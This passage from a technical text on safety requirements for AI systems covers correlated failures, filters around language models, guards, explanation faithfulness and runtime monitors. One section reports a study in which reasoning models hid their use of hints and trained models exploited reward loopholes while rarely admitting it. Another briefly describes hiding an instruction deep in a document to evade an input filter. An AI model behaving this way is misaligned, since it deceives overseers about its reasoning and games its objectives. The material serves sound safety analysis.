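If each channel fails once in 100 cases and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.0001. A correlation of 0.3 between the failures adds 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99, raising the probability to about 0.0031, or about 31 times the probability under independence.

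Engineers can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the highest acceptable failure rate for each channel. The last column below gives this rate if both channels may fail together no more than once in 10,000 cases.

| Correlation | Probability that both fail, if each fails 1% of the time | Highest failure rate allowed for each channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1 in 161 |
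| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 1 in 1,010 |
| 0.3 | 0.0031 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |

A single channel would have to meet the full target of one failure in 10,000. Adding a second, independent channel would relax the requirement on each channel by a factor of 100, but with a correlation of 0.3 between their failures, the factor is only about 3.3. When failures are rare, the probability that both channels fail therefore depends more on this correlation than on the product of their individual failure probabilities.

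The correlation is hard to measure when failures are rare. As with the No Entry signs, showing that joint failures occur in no more than one in 5,000 cases requires about 15,000 independent trials without a joint failure, which is as many as a direct test of the combined system requires. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

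### Programs that fail on the same inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had hoped to run several versions of a program in parallel and use the majority output. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked alone from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests.

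Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

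Roughly half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, several programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that this angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Programmers didn't need to copy each other to make the same mistakes, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. The result drew so much criticism that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they acknowledge that they tested one small problem and say that using several versions may still be useful, but less reliable than if the versions failed independently.

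*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. It combined five of these systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages did not prevent this. Among the 17 Rust programs, there were 419 shared failures, compared with about five expected. Many programs made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

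Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 across every possible group of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average would be about 173. Voting was therefore very effective against one bad program but much less effective against the mistake that many programs shared.

Learned perception raises the same concern. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that engineers cannot assume a low correlation between the errors of neural networks that use the same sensor. Its experiments did not cover combinations of cameras, lidar and radar, which differ more physically, so engineers still need to measure how correlated their errors are in each system.

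### Filters around a language model

Developers often put filters around a language model. An input filter checks a request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user or another program. Some filters are conventional software, such as a rule that blocks payments above a fixed amount, and others are language models.

An input filter should be required to examine everything the model receives, including attachments and encoded text. If it checks only the first 2,000 words of a document and the model reads all 20,000, an attacker can put an instruction near the end. Filters can also do harm by blocking legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, so the requirements should limit how often this happens.

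An input filter and an output filter may miss the same harmful requests. If each filter misses 5% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, 0.25% will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, about 2.0% will, which is eight times as many.

The value of 0.36 comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), a study of how often two language models accept the same false statement. The researchers tested 15 models on five datasets. They read the models' written answers and also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to extract a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

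Choosing a checker from another family, as is often advised, made little difference to the number of shared errors. Pairs from the same family accepted the same false statement 9.8% of the time, and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The formula shows why accuracy matters as much as variety. In the filter example, an output filter from another family would reduce the share of harmful requests that get through from 2.0% to 1.5%. If that filter missed 8% of harmful requests instead of 5%, the share would rise to about 1.9%.

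Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge fixed statements, so the correlation may differ when one model checks another's essay or code. Other evidence points to shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same basic design. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 75% of the time would have been right about 98% of the time.

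Testers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of statements such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers look correct because neither model contradicts itself. A low count of contradictions is therefore not evidence that the models' errors are independent. Developers should set one limit for the two filters combined and test the pair on requests whose correct treatment is known.

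### Guards that assume little about the AI

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) propose to make safety depend as little as possible on the model's error rate. They consider it infeasible to understand learned components as fully as conventional critical software, so they would pair the AI with a guard, a simpler component that checks the AI's behaviour during operation and overrides it when necessary. If engineers can build and verify the guard by conventional methods, the safety argument requires few or no assumptions about the AI.

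The clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance can determine its position and turn it back at the boundary, so a poor neural network would make the drone less useful but could not take it out of the block.

In a later paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a nuclear reactor, whose operators can keep it safe by monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows without modelling every detail of the core. They object that the AI safety frameworks they examined rely on adjusting the model itself, which they liken to a fox guarding the henhouse.

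Adding a guard changes the requirement on the model from a limit on accidents to a limit on how often the guard has to intervene. Suppose a model creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and the guard fails in one of 10,000 such situations. If the guard covers every type of danger, and its failures are independent of what went wrong in the model, an accident happens about once in ten million hours. But if it covers only 80% of the dangerous situations, the other 20% lead to an accident about once in 5,000 hours, however reliable the guard is. The guard's coverage therefore needs a separate requirement.

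Coverage is difficult for a car because the guard also has to perceive the world. If the guard reads the main system's list of nearby objects and a pedestrian is missing from the list, even a perfectly verified guard will let the car drive on. If the guard has its own neural network for perception, engineers must again estimate that network's errors and how much they overlap with the first network's. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that the two networks' errors are independent, and no strong reason to believe they are, because some scenes are hard for every system.

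A guard that uses radar and a fixed braking rule avoids learned perception, but it is crude and may brake hard for a cardboard box that the main system had correctly decided to drive over. It also covers only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American tests in which automatic emergency braking had some success against rear-end collisions but none against cars crossing at intersections.

Their compromise has several layers, like the protection systems of a nuclear plant. A main AI system drives, a second one with different perception software catches many of its errors, and a simple, conventionally verified guard acts last. The second system only has to make the guard's interventions rare enough to tolerate. If its errors overlap with the main system's, the car brakes abruptly more often, but the guard can still prevent accidents from the kinds of danger it covers.

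Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. In dense traffic, a radar could trigger emergency braking, while on a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and reduce speed. Another component would have to recognise the current conditions and select the right guard, and it would need just as much verification.

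When no adequate guard is possible, engineers can change the system's task. A driverless shuttle bus that shares the street with pedestrians has to recognise them, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it would no longer need sophisticated AI perception on a dedicated track.

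## What to require of explanations

A person who checks a model's answers is also a safeguard, but only if they can tell bad answers from good ones, which an explanation is supposed to help them do. Developers and accident investigators want explanations for other purposes, so the requirement "the system shall explain its decisions" is as vague as the general requirements for performance and robustness.

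### Who needs the explanation, and when

EASA's March 2024 guidance separates explanations for people who use a system from explanations for developers, approval authorities and investigators. Developers and investigators want detail about how the model works internally, while a pilot needs an explanation that fits the task and the time available. The requirements below are invented examples.

| User | Time available | Requirement |
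|---|---|---|
| Developer checking what a model has learned | A working day | Given explanations from two models, one with a planted shortcut, an engineer shall identify that model within a day in at least 18 of 20 trials. |
| Pilot judging an instruction to climb or descend | Seconds | In a simulator, pilots who see the explanation shall follow wrong advice at least 10 percentage points less often than pilots who see only the advice. They shall follow correct advice at most 2 points less often, and respond within five seconds. |
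| Investigator after an accident | Days | An investigator shall reproduce the output and the explanation shown to the pilot within two working days, and find the cause of the error in at least nine of ten staged incidents. |

Developers could plant a shortcut by putting a small yellow sticker on every 80 km/h sign in one model's training images. That model may then rely on the sticker instead of the digits. An engineer who guessed would get at least 18 of 20 trials right about once in 5,000 attempts.

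The pilot's requirement may be impossible to meet, because the aircraft keep getting closer while the pilot reads. EASA accepts that an explanation may be useless during a time-critical event, and suggests that training can prepare pilots to interpret the system's behaviour. If no explanation passes the simulator test, the display should show only the advice, and the pilot can read the reasons after landing.

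Investigators often need to explain the whole system. After the 2018 Uber crash, for example, a heat map of each camera image would not have shown that the tracker was discarding the pedestrian's past positions.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

The traffic sign team passed its classifier after looking at heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed for image-recognition networks. It works in five steps:

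1. The network processes the image. Its last convolutional layer, which still preserves rough positions, produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one records how strongly a learned pattern, such as a curved edge, appears in each part of the image.
2. The user chooses a class, such as "80 km/h sign". The software calculates how much the score for that class would change if the value in each grid cell rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
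3. The software averages the gradients over each feature map, which gives the map a single weight.
4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero.
5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it.

For a class score *y* and a feature map *Aₖ* with *Z* cells, steps 3 and 4 are:

αₖ = (1 / Z) · Σ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells

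L(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j)), summed over all feature maps

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 2 and −1. A cell with the values 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and shows up brightly. A cell with the values 1 and 4 gets −2, which becomes 0.

The second cell contained evidence against the class, but on the heat map it looks the same as a patch of empty sky. The map is also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues give a grid of 14 by 14 cells for two common networks, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. They acknowledge this limit with a picture of a cat. The map locates the animal but doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat".

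To get more detail, they multiplied the map by the output of guided backpropagation, a method that produces much sharper pictures. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes and pointed ears.

### Heat maps from a randomised network

The sharpness of a saliency map is a poor guide to its quality as an explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of its decisions should change completely.

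Grad-CAM's maps and maps of the plain gradients changed when the team randomised the model's layers. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps throughout. Two other methods, including the widely used integrated gradients, fell in between. In their maps, a viewer could still make out the bird from the original photo after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were unrelated to the original ones.

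In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The researchers compare such pictures to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without training. The outlines look sensible to a person because they follow the object.

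A method that fails the test may still be sound. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified version of the test. Researchers still use the original test, for example on a newer type of image network in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows only that the saliency map depends on the model's weights, but the test takes little compute and is worth requiring. The developers should run it on their own model and task.

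### Whether the highlighted parts matter

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model did. A common way to test a heat map is to remove the parts of the image it ranks highest and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* with a network that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They removed patches in steps of 5% and calculated the area under the confidence curve. A smaller area means confidence fell faster. HiResCAM, in the table, is a variant of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful.

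| How the team removed patches | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted them black | 0.347 | 0.358 | 0.355 |
| Painted them white | 0.332 | 0.383 | 0.409 |
| Used the darkest value in the scan | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.476 |
| Excluded them from the network's calculation | 0.336 | 0.417 | 0.512 |

When the team painted patches black, Grad-CAM barely beat a random order, and the difference was within the uncertainty. This was probably because the black was far darker than anything in the scans, so the network lost confidence whichever patches the team painted. When the network skipped the patches instead, Grad-CAM clearly beat the random order. The same heat map could therefore pass or fail a requirement that "the heat map shall outperform a random one", depending on whether the test blackens patches or has the network skip them.

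The network was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, so the ranking of methods may differ for a more accurate network. Poolpol and colleagues also found that most methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, even though their scores differed widely, so a doctor could not have told from the pictures which ones were faithful.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the removal method in its definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, an explanation must predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and the model's training must have covered changes of that kind. A tailored requirement could read: "When the network skips the tenth of the image that the heat map ranks highest, its confidence shall fall, on average for each class, at least twice as far as when it skips a random tenth."

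Even with a sound removal method, testers can ask different questions. Suppose a camera sees identical 80 km/h signs on both sides of the road. One explanation highlights both digits of the left sign, and another highlights the "8" on each sign.

- If the tester keeps only the highlighted parts, the first explanation does better. The left sign alone still reads 80, while two eights do not.
- If the tester deletes the highlighted parts, the second does better. Without the left sign, the right one still reads 80, but without the eights, only two zeros remain.

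Researchers call these criteria sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that the two criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" leaves several choices open and that developers have to justify those choices by how the explanation will be used. For example, a driver confirming the speed limit needs only enough evidence to support it, while an investigator studying what would have changed the system's answer needs the evidence whose removal changes it.

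An explanation can also be more reliable on some points than on others. SHAP, a popular method, divides a model's output among its input features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's results for 116 internal features of a language model with the measured effects of altering those features. SHAP's ranking of importance correlated modestly with the measured effects (0.26 to 0.28), but its results did not reliably match them on whether a feature pushed the output up or down. An engineer could use such results to decide which features to examine first, but not whether to increase or decrease them.

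*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested explanations for eight methods of modelling networks of linked items, such as products in an online shop. Only a few of the methods had explanations that consistently highlighted links that mattered more than randomly chosen ones.

### The reasons a language model gives

Language models can explain their answers in words that are easy to read, but these explanations are hard to check. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so a faithful explanation would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned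 the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

The team also trained models in settings where choosing a wrong answer earned a higher score. The models learned to exploit this in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These models date from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently. A model can also use a hint without writing out any reasoning, so its written account may be more reliable for problems it has to work through step by step. Developers can repeat the test on their own model. For a system that recommends whether to approve a repair, the requirement might be: "If adding a supervisor's opinion to the file changes the recommendation, the stated reasons shall mention that opinion in at least 95% of cases."

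### Whether people decide better

A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person reading it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw only the AI model's prediction, and others also saw a heat map. For some cases, the model was deliberately biased and might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was at least 80.

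Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed.

| AI model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 lost points, and this difference could be due to chance. A trial with the standard model alone would have made the explanations look helpful, without showing that they did little to protect clinicians from bad advice. The clinicians were answering an online survey and had little practice with heat maps, so trained users might do better.

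A requirement on decisions should specify how many wrong recommendations the trial includes. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, 50 ordinary cases would contain about one wrong recommendation. Testers need about 290 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in how often people follow it. Ten decisions from each of 29 pilots would not be enough, because a pilot who trusts the system once will probably do so again.

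### The dispute over black boxes

Two pilots' organisations, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), want much stricter rules. In their December 2025 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, they call "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. They define a black box as a system whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or trace. The organisations argue that pilots remain responsible for the flight and so need a matching degree of understanding and control. They say an AI system should offer options, show how it selected them and with what confidence, and leave the choice to the pilot.

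This position is strong on accountability, because a pilot can hardly be responsible for judging advice without any means of judging it. But the demand for options is hard to reconcile with collision avoidance, where a pilot has at most a minute and needs one instruction. Which neural networks the rule excludes also depends on what "understand" means. It excludes nearly all of them if engineers have to explain what every calculation means, but many could pass if engineers only have to trace which inputs led to which outputs.

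Others would rather rely on testing. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions, and that thorough validation establishes a medical model's safety more directly. Bloomfield and Rushby's guards are another alternative to understanding the model.

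The clinicians' results support this view for people who must act on a single recommendation. The view is weaker for failures that tests are unlikely to reveal and a guard may not cover. A model that relies on yellow stickers can pass every test until one includes a sign without a sticker, and a developer could notice the problem earlier from an explanation. The two sides therefore disagree partly because they have different users in mind.

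EASA takes a middle position, tying the need for an explanation to the user and the task. In the 2024 guidance, a system that only improves what a pilot sees needs no explanation beyond what existing cockpit rules require. One that recommends a diversion airport needs to give the pilot enough information to judge the recommendation. If a system can lower the landing gear by itself, the crew should know beforehand, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. A fully autonomous system has no user to inform, but developers and investigators still need explanations.

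EASA does not treat explanations as a substitute for other evidence. Its 2024 guidance requires assurance of the training process first, and initially excludes learned components from the two highest assurance levels. That exclusion would rule out the runway system that General Electric's engineers studied. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) adds that organisations may not need to qualify an AI tool if they fully and independently verify its outputs. This resembles the argument for safeguards, but it covers tools used by approved organisations, not AI that advises pilots in flight.

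EASA's approach is weakest on validity. The guidance discusses the detail and timing of explanations at length, but says only that the applicant should ensure they are true, without offering a method. The removal tests and planted hints could serve as one, provided the applicant justifies the choice of test.

EASA is still developing the rules. It published its first formal proposal in November 2025 and plans a second to apply the general framework to each area of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). ECA responded to the first proposal by repeating its objection to black-box AI, as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

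### When the explanation function fails

The software that produces explanations can have faults. Grad-CAM needs gradients to produce a heat map, but the software that runs a compressed model in a vehicle often cannot calculate them. Engineers might then use the original, uncompressed model for the heat map, even though it may have given a different answer. Calculating the explanation can also delay the main function if both share a processor. If the display keeps an old heat map after the camera image changes, the user sees a convincing explanation that belongs to an earlier image.

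Here is a hypothetical requirement to guard against these faults: "The explanation function shall use the same model version and input as the decision, and shall not delay the decision. If no explanation is ready within one second, the display shall show that none is available."

Attackers can also target the explanation. Poolpol and colleagues cite research in which imperceptible changes to an image altered its heat map. An attacker who has made a medical model miss a tumour could use such changes to make the heat map look normal, so that the doctor has no reason to doubt the result. This attack requires access to the digital image, so it needs testing only if the threat model includes that access. In that case, testers should attack the answer and the explanation together, because a defence that protects only the answer leaves the doctor with a misleading heat map.

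The supplier may also benefit from a flattering explanation. Shanklin and colleagues cite concerns that providers can choose explanations that are difficult to contest. An auditor can limit this by fixing the explanation method, its settings and the faithfulness test before seeing any results. A dishonest supplier could still train a model to recognise images with blacked-out patches and follow a different rule for them. Auditors can make that harder by using realistic changes, such as a different street behind the same sign, and keeping them secret until the test.

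## Monitoring and logging during operation

Tests before release cover only the conditions someone chose to test, so a system also needs runtime monitors, which check it during operation and trigger a response when something crosses a limit. One such monitor, the second network in the simulated braking system SMIRK, reduced false detections but made the system miss more pedestrians. Because a monitor can make a system less safe, it needs its own requirements.

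### Five things to watch

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety argument templates for Dstl, a British defence laboratory. The templates divide a safety monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. A learned component needs a finer division, because its behaviour can go wrong in several ways. The thresholds and responses below are invented examples for a car.

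| What the monitor watches | Signal and threshold | Response | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD conditions | Rain above 20 mm an hour for ten seconds | Slow down and leave the motorway | No sensor measures the condition that matters, such as spray from a lorry |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Image brighter or darker than 99% of the training images | Rely on radar and drive more slowly | Harmless novelty raises alarms, while a bear in ordinary daylight does not |
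| The model's uncertainty | Confidence below 0.6 for an object in the car's path | Treat the object as an obstacle | The model is confidently wrong |
| Implausible outputs | A pedestrian moves at over 12 metres a second or vanishes in open view | Keep predicting from earlier positions | The output is wrong but plausible, such as an 80 sign read as a 60 |
| Hardware | No new camera frame for 0.2 seconds | Switch to the second camera or stop | A camera that has slipped out of position still delivers fresh frames |

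ODD monitors are the easiest to verify because most apply fixed rules to measured quantities. They usually need sensors other than the model's own.

Unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty are harder to separate than the table suggests. Many methods described as detecting unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs examine the model's internal values or its confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such methods only establish whether the model reacts unusually. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs by the shape of their ears. A fox with dog-like ears produces ordinary internal values, so no threshold on those values will flag it as unfamiliar.

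### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can miss a model's errors and can also go off when the model is correct. It would not go off if the model missed an ordinary pedestrian on a clear day, but it would if the model correctly read a sign in the first snow it had ever encountered.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether three methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs could also predict an object detector's failures. They ran a standard object detector on 2,693 everyday photos of people and labelled a photo unsafe if the detector missed anyone. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a random unsafe photo as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would score 50%. The three methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%. The photos were of a familiar kind, so the misses had little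 to do with novelty.

Their own monitor, trained on labelled examples of misses, scored 92.9%. It runs each photo through the detector and through DINO, a general-purpose image network, then converts the internal values of each into a list of 64 numbers. Training makes the two lists point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone. Two random lists of that length are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so an unusual photo triggers an alarm by default.

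The next table gives the share of people the detector found in the photos each monitor accepted. Each monitor was set to a false alarm rate of 5% on familiar photos.

| Test images | No monitor | Best of the three detectors of unfamiliar inputs | Monitor trained on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photos | 64.3% | 65.5% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unusual kinds, including weather, sketches and tattoos | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

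The comparison favours the new monitor, because the other three methods had no examples of misses to learn from. A simpler network trained on the same labels, but without the detector's internal values, reached 69.1% on everyday photos. In bad weather, the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in the photos the monitor accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues also claim about 85% for new kinds of images, but their own results contradict this. They leave the monitor's delay for later work, although running a second large network on every frame could be too slow for a car.

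Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful because nobody has evidence that the model works on inputs unlike its training data, even when its output happens to be right. A system in use encounters both novel inputs and familiar ones that it gets wrong, so *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes evaluating detection of both together.

### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried a combination on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They built three monitors:

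- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach path. The ODD also excluded fog and rain, but the dataset had no weather readings to check.
- The monitor for unfamiliar inputs measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and quantity of edges. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
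- The third monitor recorded the network's internal values for correct detections during training, and rejected images that produced values outside those ranges.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images, partly because Dario and colleagues required its box to fit the runway closely. They report how many errors each monitor caught and how many correct results it rejected. The table converts their figures into shares.

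| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate in the remaining images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have caught about 40.8% of the errors, so catching almost half of them is only a small improvement. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs did hardly better than chance, and only the one for internal values did clearly better. The comparison is slightly unfair for the ODD monitor, because its job is to reject images from outside the permitted approach whether or not the network handles them correctly.

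Dario and colleagues then damaged the images artificially. With light noise, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on 68% of them. With a medium blur like frosted glass, the network's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%, but the monitor caught only 16% of the errors while rejecting 19% of the images. This kind of blur probably changes the four measured properties too little for the monitor to detect. They deliberately chose a simple method, so a more elaborate one may do better. They conclude that the combined monitors reject too many good results for a safety-critical system.

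An availability requirement would have exposed this immediately. For example, the monitors might have to accept at least 99% of the images inside the ODD that the network handles correctly.

### Adding the surroundings to an uncertainty estimate

In a car, a model's uncertainty estimate leaves out much of what the other components can measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines the estimate with the hazard analysis and the operational design domain (ODD). The example is a self-parking car that brakes when a neural network detects a nearby obstacle.

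Engineers start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and list the events that lead to it and follow from it. They use a fault tree to trace these events to measurable conditions, including rain, fog, light and speed, and divide each condition into ranges. They then turn the tree into a Bayesian network, in which each event becomes a node and each "and" or "or" gate becomes a table of probabilities. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which simulation or operating data can later refine.

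The engineers add nodes for two other sources of doubt, gaps in the training data's coverage of relevant situations and the model's own uncertainty. They measure the model's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which means running the same image through the model several times with random parts switched off and checking how much the answers disagree. During a drive, the car enters its current readings into the Bayesian network, which calculates how much confidence to place in the detector.

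A hypothetical example shows how information about the surroundings can help a monitor. Suppose the detector's repeated answers agree, and in such cases it misses 0.1% of nearby pedestrians in clear air and 3% in heavy fog. If the car's sensors put the probability of heavy fog at 70%, the estimated miss rate is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%. A monitor that checks only for disagreement would raise no alarm, because the answers agree.

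The approach is attractive because each alarm relates to an analysed hazard, but the published version has weaknesses. It measures data completeness as the number of relevant samples divided by the total, so one foggy image among ten scores the same as 100,000 among a million. The ODD limits that the software learned from simulations also conflict. In some light, a car travelling at 60 km/h without rain satisfies one rule that places it inside the ODD and another that places it outside. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate a live confidence value in a driving simulator but report neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate.

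### One correct alarm in 106

A monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate both matter because the inputs it is meant to flag are usually rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 frames is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95% of those frames and 1% of the others. A million frames contain 100 unfamiliar ones, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 familiar frames. Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 1 in 106.

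With *b* for the share of unfamiliar frames, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

P(unfamiliar, given an alarm) = b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · f)

A perfect detection rate would raise the share of correct alarms only to 1 in 101. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms correct. At ten frames a second, the original monitor raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and a driver would soon ignore it.

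Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts. Suppose it waits for three, and 1 in 10,000 groups of three frames shows something unfamiliar. If errors in successive frames were independent, a million groups would produce about 86 correct alarms and one false one. But low sun or a wet road can trigger false alarms for seconds at a time. If these conditions cause a tenth of the single-frame false alarms, a million groups would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 1 alarm in 13 would be correct.

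Confirming an alarm over several frames removes brief errors but not persistent ones. It also cannot detect an unfamiliar object that the monitor classifies as normal in every frame. Waiting for three alarms in a row adds 0.2 seconds and, if errors are independent between frames, lowers the detection rate from 95% to 86%. A requirement should count missed events and false alarms per hour of operation, after confirmation, because single-frame rates are a poor guide to either.

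### A fallback that suits the place

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the fallback, the safe or reduced mode that the alarm triggers. Suppose a car responds by stopping on the hard shoulder of a motorway, and 1 in 10,000 such stops leads to an accident. If the safety target allows unnecessary stops to cause one accident in ten million hours, the car may make only one unnecessary stop in 1,000 hours, or one in 36 million frames at ten frames a second. If the car merely slows down, more false alarms are acceptable, so engineers often set a low threshold for a mild response and a higher one for a drastic response.

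A fallback that is safe in one setting can be dangerous in another. A self-parking car can usually stop safely where it is, but a car in the fast lane cannot. An aircraft on approach can climb away and try again, but General Electric's hypothetical steering system works after touchdown, when switching it off is itself a catastrophic failure. In the Thai eye clinics, rejecting a poor photo meant another trip for the patient. An AI agent can hold a payment it flags as doubtful and ask the user, but the requirement then has to specify what happens if nobody answers.

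The fallback also determines how early the alarm has to come. A car at 100 km/h needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². If the monitor triggers only when visibility falls to 60 metres, the car cannot stop before reaching a stationary obstacle that appears at that distance, even if the monitor reacts instantly. A threshold of 120 metres leaves about two seconds to confirm the alarm and begin braking.

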